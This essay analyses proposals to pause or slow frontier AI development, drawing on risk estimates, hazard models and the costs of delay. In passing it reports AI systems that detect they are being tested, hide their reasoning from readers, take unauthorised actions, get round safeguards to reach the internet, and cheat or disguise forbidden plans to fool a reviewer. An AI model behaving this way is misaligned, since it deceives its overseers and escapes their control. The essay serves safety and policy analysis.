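Alignment researchers study why models deceive, cheat or ignore instructions, and try to train them not to. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal calculations so they can judge it by more than its behaviour. Most of this work has to happen inside the companies, which own the models and the computers.

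*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They are improving the data and practice tasks from which models learn. They also check how safe each significant new algorithm is, and whether people could still monitor the resulting model, before Anthropic uses it in training. The 25% minimum would require every frontier company to give that share of its computing power to safety research.

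More people and computing power would speed up much of this work, and AI itself might too. In the Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem, models made far more progress than two human researchers in a similar number of days. But *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* points out that developers relying on vast amounts of AI labour would need a way to know that the AI had not sabotaged the work. A model with hidden goals could leave a flaw in the safeguards it was building for its successor. Reaching 80% confidence that a model has no such goals might also be much easier than reaching very high confidence.

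Some alignment research needs calendar time too. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it and then watch the model in use. Some opponents of a pause argue that it would harm this research by forcing researchers to test their ideas on weaker models. That objection was stronger in 2023. If researchers can learn as much from today's models as Amodei says, they will not run out of things to learn in a few months, though they might during a pause of many years.

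### Security

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers its developer adjusts during training, has the model. If spies could steal the best American model, a slowdown in the United States would give their government time to build on it. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. It suggests that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead over China.

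Company engineers do most of this work. According to Mathur, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and, with Claude's help, is replacing outside software with its own. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI is finding across the industry. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

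The government could help set standards for protecting model weights. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility.

AI can now do much of the searching for software flaws, so repairing them mainly takes computing power and staff. This slows only the projects that lose those resources. Building a secure facility takes longer, and so does moving researchers into one, because they have to give up convenient tools and habits.

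### Evaluation

Evaluators test what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer claims. Anthropic works with METR, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, but the American government has put little money into such testing. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to "CAISI's $10 million", while Fist and colleagues recommend at least $84 million a year for the agency. More money would pay for more testers and make governments less dependent on METR, a non-profit that *ModelTalk* describes as having a "monopoly on trust".

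The testers also need better methods, as they discovered in August. OpenAI had found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, so it held back its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning after hearing that someone was reading it. A few weeks was not long enough to solve these problems. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

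Evaluators most need calendar time between the end of a model's training and its first use in building the next one, and a waiting period provides it. METR estimates that a full inquiry into an incident like the Hugging Face attack could take weeks or months. Evaluators might complete one in 60 to 90 days, but probably not in 14.

### Defences against biological and cyber attack

Software companies and security agencies can use a new AI model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a model as capable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government programme that provides 30 days of early access both work this way. Fist and colleagues want the National Security Agency, CAISI and two other federal cybersecurity bodies to invest more in such defences. With more engineers and computing power, these bodies could repair more software in the same 30 days. Hospitals and water companies,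 which often install updates slowly, would still need longer to benefit.

Biological defence is slower, and Fist and colleagues think this kind of advance repair is much harder there. They want Congress, the White House science office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to invest in biological defence. AI may help design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it and distribute it. More computing power does little to shorten those steps, so biological defence is probably the technical work that most justifies extra calendar time.

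A waiting period would help these defenders less than its name suggests, because it restricts only what a company does with a new model in its own research. The company could still sell the model, so attackers could use it from the first day of sale. AI Futures Project likes that the public would get models before the company's own researchers could use them, because society would have longer to adapt. But an agreement meant to prevent biological or cyber attacks would need a separate rule giving defenders access before everyone else.

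### Public institutions

A government that wants to limit frontier AI needs officials who can judge a company's risk assessment, laws that require companies to report incidents, and protection for employees who reveal violations. An agreement that includes China also needs ways to check that China is complying.

For these checks, Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of CAISI and industry to develop and test verification technology and to have a data centre built whose activities outsiders could fully verify. Two federal research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation, would set up research programmes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites as a reason for hope that frontier AI currently requires large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage.

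Institutions need calendar time more than computing power. Congress has to pass laws, agencies have to recruit, and diplomats have to negotiate, but governments can start most of this before any slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues warn that their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. AI Futures Project similarly wants governments and companies to try setting aside a small share of computing power, 5 to 20%, for safety straight away. It also wants them to choose auditors and settle what access the auditors will have.

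Evaluators should not credit an agreement with preparations that governments would have made anyway. But if governments make no preparations, companies may slow down for several months before any regulator is ready to use the time.

### Why a late month may be worth more

AI Futures Project gives two reasons to prefer a month of delay late in the automation of AI research over a month of delay now. More capable models make moving too fast more dangerous, and they can also help more with alignment and governance. A researcher working for a month with an AI model from 2028 might learn more about controlling the models of 2029 than today's researchers could in a year.

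A waiting period gains more of its time later than a fixed limit on the share of computing power, which gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and then add roughly another one and a half to three months before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. Researchers would have those later months to work with very capable AI.

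Pausing too early can be counterproductive. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that an early pause freezes development at a point where safety efforts have little leverage, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will come. The blogger prefers adjustable brakes, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate.

Another danger is a sudden catch-up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this: the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and progress can largely return to where it would have been. If the supply of AI chips doubled every year while a rule held the largest training runs at their present size for two years, companies could train with four times as much computing power as soon as the rule ended. Capabilities would then make an unusually large jump, and much of the time gained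 would be lost. Ending the restriction gradually would reduce this danger.

Governments that wait for a better moment to restrict AI may not recognise it. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the point at which companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing would be good today. By the time everyone agreed that AI had reached that point, it might already have passed more dangerous ones. Officials could also change their minds while they wait. A moderate restriction now would give regulators some practice and make a later one easier to introduce. This seems a better argument for starting early than the few weeks of delay the restriction would bring.

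### When safety research raises capabilities

Safety research can speed up the arrival of the models it is supposed to prepare for. For example, if engineers repair faulty practice tasks that reward cheating, a model trained on them will cheat less, which improves alignment. But it will also learn to solve the tasks properly, so it may be more capable too. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in this way, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart when the company knows so much more about the work.

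This creates a problem for the safety exemption in Amodei's waiting period. A company could use its new model for "safety" work from the first day, then use the findings to make its next model more capable. AI Futures Project addresses this problem in its own 25% minimum by requiring publication. A company that used this computing power to raise capabilities would have little reason to do so, because it would pay for all the work and share the results with its competitors.

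Companies would be reluctant to use their best code in published experiments because rivals could read it, so the safety research would concern systems unlike the ones that matter. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% of computing power, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and moving towards 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing more safety than capability. Auditors could let researchers keep particular details secret. For the exemption in a waiting period, the project suggests that companies might have to do all their safety research within the published share.

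### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their own delays

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training in 2026 without being legally required to. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's August delay was over Astra's hacking ability. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes another OpenAI pause in September, when the company halted training and evaluation of most of its capable models to concentrate on safety and security. An internal model had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

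Anthropic's latest delay is different because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and WPXI reports that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. But some of the work Amodei describes did not result from the delay. By the time he announced the delay on 30 November, Anthropic had fixed the 18,000 security issues and moved the first few dozen employees, and it could have done both while training went ahead. In January the company could help outsiders judge the delay by publishing which tasks its staff had finished and which of those had required training to wait.

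Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Both can be true because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a given capability. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that Monday, so the investors who bought did not seem worried about the lead.

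METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed also suggests that the delay is small. A company advancing twice as fast as it did a year ago would have to stop for half of each year to return to its old average pace. Anthropic's delay is six weeks, about an eighth of a year, and it is postponing only one training run while its other research continues.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would try a waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will use it only for safety and alignment research, and not to raise the capabilities of later models. He calls this a small first step and admits it is far shorter than the period he wants the law to require.

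The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström said the offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to put AI beyond Anthropic's control. On that assumption, six 14-day waits would gain humanity 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. Lifland, whose model allows for continuing progress, estimates a gain of about four weeks before AI can do nearly all white-collar work. He nevertheless calls the experiment "non-negligible" and thinks the practice will be useful.

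Amodei thinks that 60 to 90 days would be safer, but will not adopt them unless his competitors have to do the same. Häggström's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic waited alone, less careful companies would take the lead. That is a good reason for wanting a law, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. If Anthropic can put off a training run for six weeks, it could probably accept a longer waiting period too. By Lifland's estimates, even 14 days, if Anthropic kept to them throughout, would gain more time than the six-week delay.

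## How much risk the extra time would remove

The two to five months that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would lower the probability of catastrophe if researchers used them to make later models safer, but could raise it if researchers learned little while today's models stayed in use. To work out the change in risk, an assessor has to estimate how great the danger is without an agreement, how quickly safety work reduces it, and how dangerous the wait itself is. Whether a pause helps at all depends more on the speed of safety work than on the size of the danger, which is the main subject of public argument.

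### Estimates of the danger

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on threats to human survival, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics) tried to persuade one another. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them saying 12% or more and another quarter 0.25% or less.

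Other estimates show a similar spread. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
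| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Sceptical and concerned groups cited by Lohn | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.1% and 25% |
| AI researchers in surveys cited by Gan | Catastrophe caused by AI | 5–10% (medians) |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Irreversible takeover during 18 months of full-speed development | 75% (an example) |

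Only AI Futures Project gave its figure after the July attack on Hugging Face, so the other figures in the table don't reflect how that incident changed people's minds.

Some of the spread comes from forecasters answering different questions. An AI could take over without killing everyone, so takeover should be more likely than extinction. AI Futures Project's 75% also assumes that AI has already automated all coding and that nobody slows down afterwards. A forecast for 2100 assumes neither, and it allows for whatever the forecaster expects governments to do, possibly including a pause. Someone voting on an agreement needs the probability without one, which forecasters have to estimate separately.

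### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

In their 2024 essay on the tournament, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They see only a few ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all of them fail here.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, yet they can estimate the chance of one by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a theory that would allow the same kind of extrapolation for AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this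 estimate would apply only to current technology.

That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster with a good record might still deserve trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. An expert could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk a thousandfold without anyone finding out.

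They also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their last objection is that governments owe people an explanation for restricting their freedom, and a guess does not provide one.

The usual reply is that a government relies on an estimate even if it refuses to write one down. Suppose legislators would accept a certain pause if it removed at least two percentage points of risk. If they vote against it because the probabilities are unreliable, they have acted as though it would remove less than two points. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment under the essay, in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil. If the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, he asked, how can anyone be confident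 that restrictions would increase the risk? He did not think this settled the matter in favour of restrictions.

The reply is correct, but it does not improve the estimates. It is mainly an argument for writing down a range and the reasoning behind it, so that others can criticise both. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows how with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six, if no hidden side has a star, to four in six, if all three do. Someone who answers only "one in three" hides their uncertainty about the three unseen sides.

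Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and what they do not know. A forecaster who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, but another could say 25% with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first forecaster has largely ruled out a catastrophe. The second has ruled out almost nothing, so more research could change their mind completely. This matters for a policy meant to gain time for research.

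### When a pause lowers the risk

Gan models mathematically how a pause changes the probability of catastrophe. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard adds up to *H* over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Gan divides the hazard into two kinds, following a distinction by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of each month spent at the present level of capability, because a model has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a higher level, since nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan compares them to mountaineering, where climbers face one danger for each day they spend high up and another for each stretch they climb.

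The monthly hazard is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*)

where

- *F* is the capability of the best model, from 0 when AI fully automates coding to 1 when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- *Ḟ* is the speed at which capability rises;
- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard per month, before any protection;
- *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, before any protection;
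- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

During a pause *Ḟ* is zero, so the step hazard disappears and only the state hazard remains. Gan writes this remaining hazard as *w* = *h*(*F*)e^(−*S*). *A* is the total hazard of both kinds still ahead when development resumes, and *m* is the safety knowledge that researchers add each month of the pause.

One more month of waiting adds *w* to the total hazard. It also lowers every later hazard by a fraction of roughly *m*, which saves about *mA*. The pause therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe only if *mA* is greater than *w*. For a pause of δ months, the total hazard changes by

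Δ*H* = −[(1 − e^(−*m*δ)) / *m*] × (*mA* − *w*).

The part in square brackets is slightly less than the number of months, because waiting becomes less dangerous as researchers learn.

In an invented case, the total hazard without a pause is 0.4, which gives a 33.0% probability of catastrophe. Developers pause for 12 months at the beginning, so all of the hazard still lies ahead and *A* is also 0.4. *w* is 0.005 a month, and *m* is 0.05, which means each month of research removes about 5% of all later danger. The value of a month is 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.005 = 0.015, and the 12 months count as 9.02 months. The total hazard falls by 0.135, from 0.4 to 0.265, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 23.3%.

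If *m* is only 0.01, the value of a month is 0.004 − 0.005 = −0.001. The total hazard rises to 0.411 and the probability to 33.7%. The pause has slightly increased the risk, although nobody broke the agreement and the researchers learned something.

| *m* (safety knowledge gained per month) | Time for research to halve the danger | Probability after a 3-month pause | Probability after a 12-month pause |
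|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 34.0% | 36.9% |
| 0.01 | 69 months | 33.2% | 33.7% |
| 0.0125 | 55 months | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.05 | 14 months | 30.1% | 23.3% |
| 0.086 | 8 months | 27.5% | 16.4% |

The break-even rate of research in this example is 0.0125, or *w* divided by *A*. A pause this early can be worthwhile even if research is not very productive, because today's models are much less dangerous than the ones to come. If *w* were 0.02, research would have to proceed at 0.05 to break even. A three-month pause, which is about as much time as the waiting period might gain, changes the probability by only a few percentage points in either direction.

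The condition also makes the dispute over baseline estimates less important than it looks. If someone thinks all the hazards are a hundred times smaller, *A* and *w* both shrink by the same factor and the break-even value of *m* stays the same. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore agree on whether a pause would lower the risk while disagreeing about how much. With *m* at 0.05, the 12-month pause removes about a third of the total hazard whatever the starting point:

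| Probability without a pause | Probability with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 75% | 60% |

The baseline still matters for deciding whether the pause is worthwhile, since a fall in risk of 0.13 points justifies giving up far less than a fall of 15. Gan also leaves out the danger from rivals who keep going, representing them only by a limit on how long development may be delayed.

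### AI Futures Project's 75%, 40% and 1%

The fall in risk from 75% to about 40% under strict regulation, mentioned earlier, comes from an example by AI Futures Project. The 75% is the risk over the year and a half that full-speed development would take to get from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top experts. The 40% applies if outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps that risk, and the United States stays ahead of China.

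These figures are judgements that AI Futures Project offers "for the sake of example", and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. The fall from 75% to 40% isn't based on any data on safety research. It assumes that a slowdown would work, so it isn't evidence that one does.

The proposed limit of roughly 1% a month for each company comes from the same example. A 40% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51, and dividing this by 18 months and three companies gives 0.95% a month. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same 40% would mean about 0.6% a month. The 1% is an average, and AI Futures Project would set the monthly maximum higher because the early months should be safer than the later ones. It admits that even 1% is enormous. Per hour, that is nearly 14,000 times the risk aviation regulators allow.

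Gan uses the 75% and 40% figures to work out how productive safety research would have to be. If a year's pause at the start accounts for the whole improvement, and computing power does not grow during it, *m* must be about 0.086 (the last row of the first table on pauses above), so each month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. This value is no more reliable than the two percentages, and Gan describes the scenario's numbers as implications of those judgements.

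In the same scenario, Gan limits the risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows at most a year's delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times this limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If companies devoted all their computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2 months. Development lasts 30 months with a year's delay, so companies can meet both the limit and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Under the best policy Gan constructs, it must be at least 69% as productive.

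A legislature might fix the limit and allow the deadline to move later. If research were half as productive as assumed, Gan's way of enforcing the limit would take 25 months of delay instead of 12. It could also backfire, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models, and a low monthly risk can add up to a high one over enough months. When Gan keeps the full-speed risk at 75% and halves the productivity of research, enforcing the limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points.

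### Which restrictions remove the most risk

Whether a pause helps can depend on how companies use their computing power during it. Gan assumes that researchers learn at half the usual speed if all computing power goes to serving customers, since they can still study the models in use. If the power freed from capabilities research goes to safety instead, they learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. Suppose *m* would normally be 0.02 in the worked case. Serving only customers during the pause would lower *m* to 0.01 and raise the probability of catastrophe to 33.7%, while redirecting the freed power to safety would raise *m* to 0.043 and lower the probability to 24.8%.

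Gan also compares several restrictions, each set to cause a maximum delay of one year, in a scenario with a starting risk of 75%. The table gives the fall in risk in percentage points, and a minus sign marks a rise.

| Restriction | Research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Half the knowledge carries over to the strongest models | Research speeds up with more computing power |
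|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 | 47.2 | 70.9 |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 67.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 16.6 |
| Only older models may assist research | 6.8 | −12.1 | −0.1 | 36.0 |

The restriction to older models does worst in all but the last column. It resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposes, though Gan's version is far longer, at 21 months in the main scenario. Like the waiting period, it gains most of its time late, when the models in use are already dangerous and each extra month with them adds considerable risk. It also moves no computing power to safety research. An agreement that copies Amodei's fourth principle without requiring safety work during the wait could do poorly for the same reasons.

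AI Futures Project prefers late months because stronger models can do more of the safety research. But in Gan's main scenario an early month is worth more, and from about month 16 of 18 another month of waiting does more harm than good. When Gan assumes that stronger models triple research productivity by the end of the period and that half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a year's pause moves to month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 adds only about three points to the 45 that an immediate pause would gain. How far safeguards transfer to stronger models therefore affects both whether and when to pause.

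The rule that *mA* must exceed *w* assumes that developers follow the same path at the same speed after the pause. But computing power would keep growing during the pause, so they could resume faster. In Gan's scenario, they would then spend less time at the most dangerous levels, so an early 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. This result assumes that a step is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. People who fear a sudden catch-up after a pause believe it is more dangerous, and if they are right, the pause could raise the probability of catastrophe.

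### Evidence on how fast research reduces the danger

According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. An experiment from August 2026 gives some idea of how quickly AI can do part of that research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways of training other models to avoid ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests.

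For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results. A separate program scored each method on three to five public tests and rejected any that made the model significantly less capable. Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden to check that the models had not just learned to pass the public ones.

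The best methods improved behaviour on all ten failures, including on the hidden tests, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the humans. This comparison favours the AI, though, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. In two runs on flattery, one of the ten failures, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

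In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best version scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This task is close to what a developer would need during a pause, when existing models would have to help make their successors safe.

None of this gives a value for *m*. A model that flatters its users less is better behaved, but nobody knows how much this lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. AI researchers also cannot work towards a score for a failure that nobody has thought to test. Some failures may appear only after days of independent work,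 so experiments on them would each take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that this may make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

Fast automated research is also an ambiguous argument for a pause, because it raises *m* but also makes full-speed development safer, which lowers *A*. The extra months matter most for failures that researchers can't find or fix this quickly, and the study provides the least evidence about those.

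AI systems that do research also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found that theirs cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by luck, and in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, but note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

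In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that honest mistakes could be enough to make automated research dangerous. They focus on questions that have no clear score, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour in use. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake, so a hundred studies that agree might be little better as evidence than one. Scientists in other fields can correct such errors through later experience, but a developer who wrongly believes a very powerful model is safe may not be able to correct the error after using it.

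Bowkis and colleagues' argument is not based on measurement, but it shows how a pause could seem more successful than it was. In the worked case, officials who believed that *m* was 0.05 would think a year's pause had cut the risk to 23.3%. If many of the findings were wrong and *m* was really 0.01, the actual risk would be 33.7%. The officials might then allow a model they would have stopped had they known the actual risk.

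Researchers could roughly estimate *m* by measuring how quickly safety work reduces smaller failures. A company would count how often a model breaks out of a test environment or falsifies its records, then repeat the count after six months of safety work on the same model. If *m* were 0.05, the failure rate should fall by about 26%, compared with 6% if *m* were 0.01. For a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts, tens of thousands of runs would be enough to distinguish the two. The company would also have to check that the safeguards transfer to its next model, because *m* includes only knowledge that still works there.

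## What waiting would cost

If more capable AI would have cured diseases or made people richer, a pause delays those benefits. It can also create new dangers, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. To compare these harms with a reduction in risk, officials need a common unit, such as expected deaths. More than 8 billion people are alive today, so one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

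| Cost | Unit | What officials could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Later medical advances | Deaths | The length of the delay, but not the missing cures |
| Later growth | Share of income | Sales and use of existing models |
| A rival catches up | Months of lead, then points of risk | The gap between the best public models |
| Work moves out of sight | Chance of an undetected breach | Declared chips and data centres |
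| A jump after the pause | Speed of progress on resuming | The stock of computing power |
| Entrenched companies | Number of companies at the frontier | That number, and their prices |
| Powers that outlast their purpose | Years of unnecessary restriction | Whether governments keep to the end date |

The state hazard of keeping today's models in use is another downside of waiting, but the earlier estimates of the risk removed already subtract it.

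### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If it prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 0.8-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. The two to five months of delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would result in 10 to 26 million deaths.

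These figures are upper limits. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach patients. If AI prevented a tenth of all deaths in its first year, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or less than 0.1 points. Amodei wants to slow down, but he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

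Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

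If waiting makes the launch safer, the choice is about timing. In Bostrom's model people should wait until another year of safety work would save fewer years of life than ordinary deaths cost. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

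| Risk of launching today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety work moves at a middling speed, because very slow work makes waiting pointless and very fast work finishes early. Bostrom also tries discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. At 3% a year, the 8-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years, because discounting reduces the value of distant centuries of extra life far more than that of the next few decades. Discounting can instead shorten the delay if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, since an impatient person would want it sooner.

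Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, not the generations that extinction would prevent. He says he found in an earlier paper that including those generations could justify very long delays. An average also doesn't show that, at the 97% limit, everyone would almost certainly die in exchange for a small chance of living for many centuries. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, the best delays get longer.

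His results also differ among people alive today, because the old and the sick have more to lose from a delay than the young and healthy. By Bostrom's reasoning, a legislature that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose a shorter pause.

Häggström, who criticised Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as too short, calls Bostrom's position "abhorrent" accelerationism in *full speed ahead*. But in many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to develop quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance unusually fast once researchers can study a finished system that isn't yet widely deployed. His paper is a better argument against pausing now than against preparing to pause later, and he warns that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

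### Growth and Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones weighed growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and a planner chooses how long to run it to maximise total welfare. Bostrom lists the paper among earlier studies that mostly count future generations as well as living people.

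Jones's answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra money to people falls as they get richer. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), growth outweighs the danger in his model only if that value falls slowly, or if people expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of welfare, and AI would permanently multiply income by 100 but might kill everyone first. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (about 0.7 units), the hundredfold rise adds 4.6 units, and people should accept a risk of up to 4.6/10.6, or 43%. If the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the whole rise adds only 0.99, and the limit drops to 14%. The discount rate makes no difference here because the gain and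 the loss would both start immediately and last equally long. It matters when growth takes decades to make people rich, since a planner who discounts those decades has less reason to take the risk.

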